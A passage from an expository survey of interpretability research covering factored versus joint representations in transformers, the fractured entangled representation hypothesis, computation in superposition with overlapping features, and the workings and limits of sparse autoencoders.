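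One process in the experiments, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the symbols 0, 1 and 2. At the start, each state has probability 1/3. With the settings of the main experiment, a 0 changes the vector of state probabilities to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). A second 0 changes it to about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), whereas a 1 after the first 0 would change it to about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The three probabilities sum to 1, so the vector varies in two dimensions.

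Now let several processes run in parallel, with each token recording what all of them emit. A network could track the probability of every combination of hidden states, which is a joint code, or keep a separate predictive vector for each process, which is a factored code. If factor n has dₙ states, the two codes vary in different numbers of dimensions:

joint: (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

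With two factors of two states each, the joint code has four probabilities that sum to 1, so it needs three numbers. The factored code needs only two, p and q, the probabilities that the first and second factors are in their first states. If the factors are independent given the context, the four joint probabilities are pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q), so the factored code represents the distribution exactly. But p and q can't represent a correlation, since they can both be 1/2 whether the two factors always match or are unrelated.

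Whether a factored code stays exact as tokens arrive depends on whether the process is conditionally independent. This means that once we know which token appeared, each factor's hidden state evolves separately. In symbols,

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾,

where ⊗ means that every entry of the large matrix is a product of one entry from each small matrix. If the joint probabilities start out as products, each update then multiplies the parts separately and they remain products. The condition still lets factors influence one another through the symbols they emit.

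### Five hidden factors

For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues combined three copies of Mess3 with two copies of Bloch Walk, a process that emits one of four symbols and whose predictive vectors also vary in two dimensions. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations of symbols became one token. Token 200 might stand for the symbols 2, 0, 1, 3 and 1, but the transformer received only the token's number. A joint code for this data varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored code in 5 × 2 = 10.

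A linear regression on the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, recovered the predictive vectors of all five factors. This doesn't show which code the network used, because a linear regression could also recover each factor's probabilities from a joint code, where they are sums of entries. Olah's probe for "red" succeeds on a local code for the same reason.

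Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. The factored code would need 10 of these directions to explain 95% of the variance, and the joint code would need 135. An untrained network needed about 100, and training reduced this to 11.

The main network was 120 wide, too narrow for the complete joint code, so its result alone is weak evidence that training favors factored codes. A network 480 wide had room for either code, and it also came close to the factored prediction. Sequences of 33 or 101 tokens gave results similar to those from the original eight-token sequences.

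Shai and colleagues used a "vary-one" analysis to locate each factor in the activations. They varied one factor's symbols while holding the other four sequences fixed, subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting, and ran a principal component analysis on what remained. The five factors took up 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when the researchers pooled the data, so they shared only a little space.

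The second measure is more informative than dimension counts, which can't distinguish perpendicular lines from lines at 60 degrees because both pairs span two dimensions. It measures overlap by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, giving 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. The overlap fell sharply during training for all ten pairs of factors, but only in each factor's two main directions. The theory predicts those two directions, so the result is close to a disentangled code.

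The separation begins in the embedding, the table that gives each token its initial vector. After training, the table has about 12 significant dimensions, consistent with two dimensions for each three-symbol factor and three for each four-symbol factor. Within a factor's subspace, however, activations overlap when their contexts lead to similar predictions, even though the network has plenty of spare dimensions. As with the circle of months, this overlap is useful and isn't caused by crowding.

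In another experiment, Shai and colleagues linked the factors in a chain, so that each factor's symbols changed the rules for the factors after it. This made the factors correlated but left them conditionally independent, and 10 dimensions explained 95% of the variance. So correlation alone doesn't prevent a factored code, which matters because real factors are rarely independent.

### When factoring loses information

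Shai and colleagues then made the factored code inaccurate by replacing some tokens at random. This breaks conditional independence because each token reflects either all five factors or none of them. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be on or off, and a token indicates that both are on. If the token has an even chance of being noise, both factors are on with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.625. Each factor alone is on with probability 0.75, so if the two were independent, both would be on with probability 0.75² = 0.5625. A code that keeps only the two separate probabilities loses this correlation.

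At every noise level tested, from 0.1% to 50% of tokens, the transformer's activations shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With noise on up to 5% of tokens, they stayed close to the factored code. With 10% or more, they gradually gained dimensions, but even at 50% the final activations resembled the factored prediction more than the joint one.

Shai and colleagues infer that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that they tend to favour factored solutions beyond what the data require. A simpler explanation is that gradient descent learns the separate factors first because they provide the easiest early gains, and learns the correlations between them later. The output layer may also favour separate subspaces, because it computes each token's score as a sum. For independent factors, the log-probability of a token is also a sum, of the log-probabilities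 of its five symbols. The noise experiments show that a factored phase comes first, but they don't distinguish between these explanations.

The tendency is weaker in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a running summary. With the original five independent factors, about 10 dimensions explained 95% of the variance in a simple recurrent network (RNN) of width 32, and about 16 did at width 64. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which use gates to control what they keep, already spread the variance over more dimensions at width 32. An RNN of width 256, wide enough for the joint code, still ended closer to the factored one. Shai and colleagues don't know whether the difference comes from the architecture or from how it trains.

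A recurrent network may also change how many dimensions it uses from moment to moment. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) reports that activity in trained RNNs expands into more dimensions when the ideal probabilities for different variables become entangled. Most of the expansion is into many directions that normally carry little variance. A principal component analysis that pools activations from every moment, like that of Shai and colleagues, wouldn't reveal these changes.

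All the networks that Shai and colleagues trained had ample room for a factored code, which needed 10 dimensions, while the narrowest network had 32. They didn't test networks with too few dimensions to keep the factors orthogonal, such as a layer of width 120 that has to represent 61 two-dimensional factors when only 60 can fit at right angles. Every token also carried information about all five factors, whereas superposition works best with features that are usually absent. These results agree with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which also give always-active features orthogonal directions. Shai and colleagues add that a network can learn the factors from tokens that don't explicitly identify them.

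Shai and colleagues expect large language models to learn factored codes too, because a joint code for everything in their training data would need an impossible number of dimensions. This is a good argument against a purely joint code, but the factors together could also need more dimensions than a large model has. Its code would then be both factored and superposed, like Thorpe's semi-distributed code.

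### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) argues that networks can perform well despite having poor representations. According to its fractured entangled representation hypothesis, networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to develop representations with two faults. A representation is fractured if several separate mechanisms do the work of one concept, as when a network adds pencils one way and chickens another. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the background foliage. The paper calls the ideal alternative a unified factored representation.

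Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing favourites from sets of 15. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The activations of any hidden neuron across all the pixels also form a picture, so a researcher can see everything the neuron does. Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm started with small networks and changed their weights, neurons and connections over many generations. It had no target image, and visitors followed what interested them.

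One of the pictures they discovered was a skull. Kumar and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error, to train another network to draw the same skull. They wanted both networks to have the same architecture, but the evolved network was an irregular graph whose connections skipped layers, and SGD failed to reproduce the skull on that graph in all three attempts.

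They therefore converted the graph into an ordinary layered network, a step they call layerization. Where a connection skipped layers, they added neurons that passed its value along unchanged. The converted network performs exactly the same computation as the original. They then trained this architecture from new random weights for 100,000 steps on every pixel of the image. The resulting skull looked the same as the evolved one.

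Layerization shows that the architecture could represent the evolved solution, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why SGD failed to find it. But a layered network also has many connections that the evolved graph lacked, which allow many other ways to produce the skull image.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network contained only 24 distinct patterns. The SGD network built the skull from a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two halves matched only at the output.

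Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. Most changes to this network preserved the skull's symmetry, but changes to the SGD network usually distorted the skull and made it asymmetrical. The published examples show both networks at their best, and the complete set is available online. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, while weights in the SGD version often changed the stem, body and colour together.

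A factored code can look disordered when rotated, so Kumar and colleagues checked for rotation. The principal components of the SGD network's activations were slightly more organised than its neurons but still far from the evolved network's patterns. Changing the weights in random directions also distorted the SGD skull but left the evolved one symmetric. Algebra supports their conclusion about symmetry, because if a rotation could make every feature symmetric, every neuron would be a weighted sum of symmetric patterns and therefore symmetric too. The random changes are weaker evidence about whether the mouth and eyes are separate, because a random direction would mix them even in a well-factored code. Networks that used only ReLUs had the same kind of disorder.

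### From one image to large models

A single picture contains no evidence that the width of a skull's mouth can vary. The SGD network had to match the colour of each pixel, and many internal arrangements do that equally well. Locatello and colleagues identified a similar problem, in which the data do not determine the factors and something else has to select them.

In Picbreeder, the selection came from the network's history. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, well before any image looked like a skull, and later changes built on it. People also chose which pictures survived, and they tend to like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. The fixed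 target may therefore matter more than SGD.

Kumar and colleagues treat the picture as a miniature version of everything a language model knows, with each pixel as a question and its colour as the answer. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because a large model sees the same regularity in many examples, which might lead it to replace separate mechanisms with one. Transformers also share weights in ways that these small networks don't, but Kumar and colleagues don't know whether that reduces or increases fracture.

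Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in all three trials. GPT-4 could do both. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence. Such failures could come from separate mechanisms for the same skill, or other tendencies, such as keeping a sentence grammatical, could sometimes override a single shared mechanism. A later model's correct answer is also ambiguous, since the model could have unified its mechanisms or just learned more special cases. Studies of models' internals provide more direct evidence, and Kumar and colleagues cite several that found collections of narrow rules, such as rules for adding numbers within certain ranges or updating particular squares on an Othello board.

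### Fracture is different from superposition

Fracture is about how many mechanisms a network has for one concept, and superposition is about how many features share a layer's dimensions. A wide layer could contain two copies of a counting mechanism in orthogonal subspaces, which would be fracture without superposition. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the features' directions overlap, but nothing is fractured because each feature has only one direction.

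Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons probably result from fractured and entangled circuits. The toy model shows that superposition can also arise without fracture. Fracture could still make superposition worse, since redundant copies would compete for the same dimensions.

Entanglement is closer to superposition, because in both cases one thing disturbs another. But in superposition, interference between sparse features is occasional, and a ReLU can often remove it. In the SGD skull network, disturbances occurred whenever someone changed a weight, whether or not the layer had more features than dimensions.

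A code can also be factored and fractured at once. In Shai and colleagues' main experiment, the three Mess3 processes followed identical rules. The transformer kept their predictive vectors in nearly separate subspaces, but the analysis doesn't show whether it updated them with one shared mechanism or three separate ones. Only a shared mechanism would count as unified, rather than fractured, in Kumar and colleagues' sense.

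### What would decide between the two accounts

Shai and colleagues describe their results as a reason for representational optimism, the view that Kumar and colleagues criticise. Both groups could be right about their own networks, because the transformers were trained on data in which the factors varied in a great many combinations, while the skull network was trained on one fixed image.

A direct test would be to train the skull network on many skulls whose mouths, eyes and outlines vary independently. Kumar and colleagues propose experiments with two, four, eight or even trillions of skulls. If the effects of changing a weight became more orderly as the number of skulls grew, the original disorder was probably due to the lack of variation. If the network drew every skull well but these effects stayed disordered, the fracture hypothesis would hold even under conditions that favour factoring.

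The transformers need a similar test. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets fracture as a difference between representations that agree on all observed data but disagree under intervention. Regressions and dimension counts use only naturally occurring activations, so they could miss this difference. Researchers could alter the activations in one factor's subspace and check whether only the predictions for that factor change. They could also alter weights, as Kumar and colleagues did. For the synthetic processes, researchers already know which subspaces to alter, but in a language model they would first have to find them.

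A compact representation may not be factored. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest description of a skull might have no separate control for winking or for widening the jaw. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to the work on Picbreeder, trains a network to perform its task and also to have representations that an autoencoder can compress. The transformers' activations became compact without a compression term in their training objective.

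Neither paper tests a layer that is too narrow for its factors. Researchers could extend Shai and colleagues' experiment by adding factors until their total size exceeded the layer's width, and varying how often each factor affects the tokens. If the toy models are a good guide, rarely active factors would share dimensions, while factors that are always active would keep separate subspaces and the network would stop representing the least useful of them.

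## Computing with overlapping features

A network that stores features in overlapping directions must also compute new features from them. Interference affects each readout only once if the network just stores features, but in a computation, each layer builds on the slightly wrong outputs of the layer before it. If each layer doubled the error, an error of 0.01 would grow to 0.64 after six layers, which is too large for later layers to distinguish a present feature from an absent one. A deep network therefore has to remove errors during the computation.

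Theoretical work on this problem mostly uses binary features and the logical AND, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Overlapping inputs are only a minor obstacle if every AND has its own neuron. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions the input vector needs when the features have random directions and a separate threshold unit reads each pair. If k of n features are active, and n grows much faster than k, the vector needs between 2 and 16 times k log n dimensions, depending on where the threshold is and how strictly errors are limited. Errors tend to cluster, because an unusually high readout for one feature can cause errors in many of the ANDs that include it.

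A network that uses a separate neuron to compute the AND of each pair of features needs 499,500 neurons for a thousand features. Computation in superposition means computing more such functions than there are neurons, so the ANDs have to share neurons, as the features do.

### All the ANDs in one layer

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes the AND of pairs of features. Suppose first that each of the n features has its own input. Each neuron connects to a small random share p of the inputs, with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it outputs the number of active features among its inputs minus one, or zero if none is active. To read the AND of features A and B, we average the outputs of the neurons that connect to both.

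Each of those neurons outputs 1 if only A and B are active, and 0 if only A is active. Other active features cause errors because they connect to some of the same neurons. With p at 5% and five active features in total, the readout averages 1.15 when A and B are both active, 0.20 when only one is, and 0.02 when neither is. A threshold of 1/2 separates the first case from the other two.

A larger p gives each pair more neurons to average over, but it also increases the errors from other features. In a layer of d neurons, each pair shares about p²d neurons, or 25 if d is 10,000 and p is 5%. Hänni and colleagues set p to log² n/√d. The error then shrinks as the layer widens, and for a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as a power of log n. This result is about very large n. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the factor log⁸ n in the bound is about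 25 billion for a million features.

Overlapping inputs make the task harder because the layer must first estimate each feature with a linear readout, and the errors in these estimates reach its neurons. The paper's abstract gives a width of about n^(2/3) for this case, ignoring logarithmic factors, while one of its theorems gives about √n for a suitably chosen input code. The n^(2/3) figure applies to deep networks because of how errors add up between layers.

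### Correcting errors between layers

Hänni and colleagues require every readout to be within a tolerance ε of the correct value, 0 or 1. A threshold separating the two cases isn't enough, because inputs on either side of it could be arbitrarily close together. A layer's output changes only at a limited rate, so it couldn't turn such inputs into a clean 0 and a clean 1.

Their error-correction layer takes a noisy code for n features and produces a cleaner one. Each feature has a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign, +1 or −1, for each neuron in the set. The layer works in three steps:

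1. It estimates every feature with a linear readout.
2. It adds each estimate, with the appropriate sign, to the neurons in that feature's set.
3. It rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function made of ReLUs.

If the errors in a neuron's total add up to less than 1/3, rounding removes them completely. The new code still has some interference because the sets overlap, but the amount of interference no longer depends on the input errors.

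The limit on n comes from the second step. Suppose k is a small constant and each estimate has an error of about 1/√d. Each neuron receives estimates of about n/√d features, and their random signs make the errors partly cancel, so the total error is about

(1/√d) × √(n/√d) = √n/d^(3/4).

The typical total interference stays below a fixed limit only if the number of features, n, grows no faster than d^1.5, where d is the number of neurons. With 10,000 neurons and 40,000 features, the typical total is 0.2, which rounding can usually remove. With the same number of neurons and a million features, it is 1, and rounding fails.

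A deep network can then alternate AND layers with error-correction layers. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a network of width about n^(2/3)k² and depth 2L can emulate an L-layer circuit with n logic gates per layer on all but a negligible fraction of the allowed inputs. At fixed k, a network of width d can therefore emulate a circuit of width about d^1.5. The published argument for this result is a sketch, and some of its supporting material is still in draft.

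The circuit has to be sparse, with at most k features active in the input and after every layer. The one-layer result keeps k fixed as n grows. The deep result lets k grow up to about d^(1/3), which is 21 for a width d of 10,000 if we ignore constants. However, the required width includes a factor of k², so a circuit with ten active features needs a network a hundred times as wide as a circuit with one. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that a significant fraction of the features in real networks may not be sparse.

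If real networks correct errors this way, they should suppress small disturbances to their activations, but less strongly along feature directions, which carry the signal. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on six open language models. They obtained candidate feature directions from pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then pushed the activations of an early layer in those directions and measured the change near the end of the model, where small pushes had little effect.

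The next experiment compared pushes along one direction with pushes along mixtures of two, and summarised the results with an exponent p. The exponent is 2 if only the overall size of a push matters, and higher if the model is especially sensitive to the individual directions. It was about 2.3 for the concept directions and about 2 for random ones. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an equal mixture has to be about 5% larger than a push along either one to have the same effect. The difference is small but appeared in all six models. It supports computation in superposition only indirectly, because nobody knows the models' true features.

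### How many features a network can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits on any scheme for computing with overlapping features. In their tasks, m is the number of output features. One task is to compute m chosen ANDs in a given order, and another is to rearrange m features.

The lower bound follows from how much information the weights must contain. A thousand features can be ordered in 1000! ways, and an architecture that can produce any of these orders needs different weights for each. Distinguishing them takes about 8,530 bits, so a single square matrix of 8-bit weights would need at least 33 rows. For m features, the weights must contain on the order of m log m bits. A network with a constant number of square layers and a constant number of bits per weight therefore needs at least about √(m log m) neurons. A similar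 bound holds even if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed fraction of the test inputs, provided it is less than half.

For these tasks, d neurons can therefore compute at most about d²/log d features, although they can store exponentially many. The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family, and a network with one fixed task may need fewer neurons. The all-pairs layer of Hänni and colleagues can compute about n²/2 ANDs with fewer than n neurons because its list of ANDs is fixed, so the weights don't have to specify it.

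Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that uses about √m log m neurons, close to the lower bound. In its basic form, each AND has its own random set of neurons. Each active input adds 1 to every neuron in the set and the bias subtracts 1, so a signal remains only if both inputs are active. Assigning sets to ANDs works best when each input feeds only a few ANDs, so Adler and Shavit handle heavily used inputs separately. Hänni and colleagues instead assign a set to each input and read each AND from the neurons that its two inputs' sets share.

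The network removes its errors completely at each stage, so copies of it can run one after another. However, the main construction allows only two active features at a time. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by about k2ᵏ log n, and the k2ᵏ factor alone is 10,240 when k is 10.

### Whether training finds such circuits

These constructions use hand-designed weights. In later work, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found sets of neurons devoted to particular outputs in small networks trained on ANDs. But Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer even when its weights are random. A successful probe for an AND therefore doesn't show that training built a circuit for it or that the network uses it.

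One trained example was the "compressed computation" model that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 100 inputs, most of them usually zero, and must output x + ReLU(x) for each using only 50 ReLU neurons. A fixed random matrix W first embeds the inputs in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A naive solution computes 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignores the other 50. If an active input is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, ignoring its ReLU gives a mean squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained model had a lower loss and handled all inputs about equally well, so it appeared to compute 100 nonlinear functions with 50 neurons.

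Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to noise from the embedding. The residual stream should carry x straight to the output, but the embedding directions overlap slightly, so each input arrives mixed with small amounts of the others. What arrives is WᵀWx, and the neurons have to supply the rest of the target:

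ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WᵀW.

The second term is linear, so the neurons can reduce the loss by fitting it without computing any extra ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the model no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A model trained with M also returned to the naive loss as soon as they fine-tuned it without M. With random mixing matrices, the advantage over the naive solution grew as the typical size of an entry rose to about 0.03, and shrank beyond that.

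A simple baseline factorises M into two smaller matrices and uses them as the network's weights. It beat the naive loss over a range of noise levels and followed a similar pattern to the trained model, but didn't reach as low a loss. The mixing term therefore seems necessary for the advantage, though its exact mechanism is still unclear. The curves also come from single training runs without error bars.

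Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) followed up this critique in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* by removing the direct path and training the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either compute one ReLU perfectly and miss another, with errors of 0 and 1, or get both partly right, with errors of 0.8 each. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.28, which favours the first option, but the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours the second.

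The network again learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest when trained on squared error. Training on the fourth power of the error made it learn all 100 about equally well, with a loss 28 times lower than the naive solution's. Each input used five to seven neurons, and ten to twelve inputs shared each neuron. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. These results are much better evidence of computation in superposition than the original loss was, although the network's outputs are systematically too small.

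*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks. After training with the fourth power of the error, a linear rule could identify every feature when up to four were active at once in the narrowest networks, and up to ten in the widest. After training with squared error, such a rule failed for at least one feature even when only one feature was active. Training can also produce circuits unlike the designed ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a network on the all-pairs AND task and found dense circuits, whereas the designed ones are sparse.

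### Separate factors, shared attention heads

Computations can also share parts of a network when their features don't overlap. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines attention heads in transformers trained on factored processes like those of Shai and colleagues. In these transformers, the factors occupy orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head has an attention pattern, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets, and a matrix that determines what the head writes into the residual stream. The outputs of all the heads in a layer add up, and the predictions depend only on the total.

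Suppose factor A requires the last token with weight 0.6 and the second-to-last token with weight 0.3, and factor B requires them with weights 0.8 and 0.1. One solution gives each factor its own head. In another, one head attends only to the last token and writes 0.6 of its information into A's subspace and 0.8 into B's. A second head attends only to the second-to-last token and writes 0.3 into A's subspace and 0.1 into B's. Both solutions produce the same total, but in the second, each head contributes to both factors and neither attention pattern resembles the weights for A or B.

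The trained transformers showed this freedom. Some heads specialised in one factor, some shared a factor with other heads, and others contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the process that generated the data. The study introduces a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the attention patterns with what the heads write into each subspace. In the example above, it would recover the weights 0.6 and 0.3 for factor A under either solution.

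A factored representation therefore doesn't guarantee modular computation. Removing one head from the second solution would worsen the predictions for both factors, even though the factors themselves are perfectly separate. If a single head has no interpretable role, that is also only weak evidence of superposition, since the sharing here doesn't come from a shortage of dimensions.

Language models may share heads in a similar way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into components and finds that most components that determine attention patterns have nonzero weights in every head of their layer. This is only weak evidence of shared computation, since a nonzero weight may have little effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits that language models use for different tasks. The parts that circuits share are mostly MLP blocks, the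 layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers, while attention heads appear mainly in the parts specific to one task. The amount of sharing found depends partly on the method used to find circuits. With one method, the shared part of two circuits was between 11% and 31% of the two combined, and with another it was larger.

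## Recovering features from activations

To interpret a layer, a researcher has to recover features from its activations, and the work involved depends on how the layer encodes them. If each feature has its own neuron, the researcher only needs to see which inputs activate each neuron. If the code is factored but rotated, the researcher must first find the right directions or subspaces, which are orthogonal to one another. In a superposed code, no rotation separates the features. The researcher must find more directions than the layer has neurons and determine which few of them are active on a given input.

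### How sparse autoencoders work

Learning such a list from data is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. Traditional methods solve a separate optimisation problem for every activation vector, which is too slow for language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, point out. An SAE instead trains an encoder to estimate all the strengths in one step. In the version that *Scaling Monosemanticity* used, the encoder and decoder are

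fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here h is the network's activation and ĥ its reconstruction. Researchers call the SAE's units latents. Each latent has encoder weights eᵢ, which detect it, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which is the SAE's estimate of a feature direction. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes latent activity with weight λ, which pushes most latents to zero. If the penalty omitted the length ‖dᵢ‖, training could make every strength tiny and every direction long, which would make the penalty negligible without reducing the number of latents used.

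The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of the features it does find. Suppose a single feature has strength 1 and a direction of length 1, and the SAE's latent assigns it strength f. The loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes any strength below a learned threshold but leaves larger ones unchanged.

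### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest SAE therefore had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones.

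In a random sample of latents from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so these latents were not just copies of neurons. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to a spelling mistake in English prose.

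Examples like these show what activates a latent, but they don't show what it does. To test that, the team clamped latents, which means fixing one at a chosen strength α while the model runs. The procedure computes the reconstruction error h − ĥ, changes the one latent, decodes, and adds the error back. Everything else cancels, so the new activation is

h + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ.

Clamping therefore amounts to adding a multiple of one direction. Clamping the bridge latent to ten times its usual maximum made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping the code-error latent to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code, and a large negative value made it ignore a real bug. When asked about a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 if a latent for addition was clamped on.

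Barez and colleagues recommend three tests for a latent: whether activating it produces the behaviour, whether removing it removes the behaviour, and whether its effects stay within the concept. The Sonnet examples mostly pass the first test. But results obtained at several times the natural maximum strength are weak evidence about what the direction does at ordinary strengths.

### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

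The latents an SAE finds depend on how many it has. As that number grows, one latent often splits into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is an improvement. It could also split into latents that only detect particular words. In the extreme, an SAE with one latent for every training example would reconstruct its training data perfectly without explaining any of it.

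Absorption is a more serious fault because it makes a latent unreliable. A latent for "starts with S" may respond to most such words but not to "short", because a latent specific to "short" already includes the "starts with S" direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + t, where s represents "starts with S", t is specific to the word, and both are perpendicular unit vectors. Two separate latents would each have strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent in the direction (s + t)/√2, with strength √2, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ.

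The sparsity penalty can also lead an SAE to turn a factored code into a joint one. Thorpe's semi-local code for sixteen coloured shapes has eight features, one for each of four colours and four shapes, with directions all at right angles. A red triangle is the sum of the directions for red and triangle. An SAE with eight latents can learn these features, with a penalty of 2λ per object. An SAE with sixteen latents can learn one for each whole object, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ and gives a lower loss. Its latents are easy to label as "red triangle" or "blue square", but the network has no separate features for these combinations. Interpretable latents are therefore not evidence of superposition, even if they outnumber the neurons.

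When an SAE is retrained with a different random seed, often fewer than half of its latents reappear, according to Barez and colleagues, and the rare ones vary most. One likely reason is that when feature directions overlap strongly, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation, so the data don't determine a single answer.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real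 networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This test is hard because the layer is close to the limit of what any decoder could recover. For these numbers, the compressed-sensing formula k log(n/k) gives about 100 dimensions, ignoring constants. But the TopK result shows that the directions were recoverable in the first setting, and the explained variance did not reveal that the other designs had missed them.

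Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues used activations from Google's open model Gemma-2-2B to compare trained sparse autoencoders with versions that had little freedom to learn. In the least restricted version, the decoder directions started at random, and each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Restricted baseline |
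|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents, scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from individual latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The standard scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found a network's features. But the baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it has learned, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the decoder was fully frozen, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6.

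Other comparisons test whether SAEs are useful. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures how well different methods steer a model towards a concept such as baseball. A language model rates each response on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. In the original results, SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

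Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained much better results. They chose and labelled latents by comparing their activity with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, instead of using descriptions written by a language model, and they tuned the strength of each latent separately. The SAEs then came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but still did worse than prompting. Poor labels and a poor choice of latents therefore seem to explain much of the earlier failure. However, this approach requires labelled data, and SAEs were attractive mainly because they needed none.

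### Features with more than one dimension

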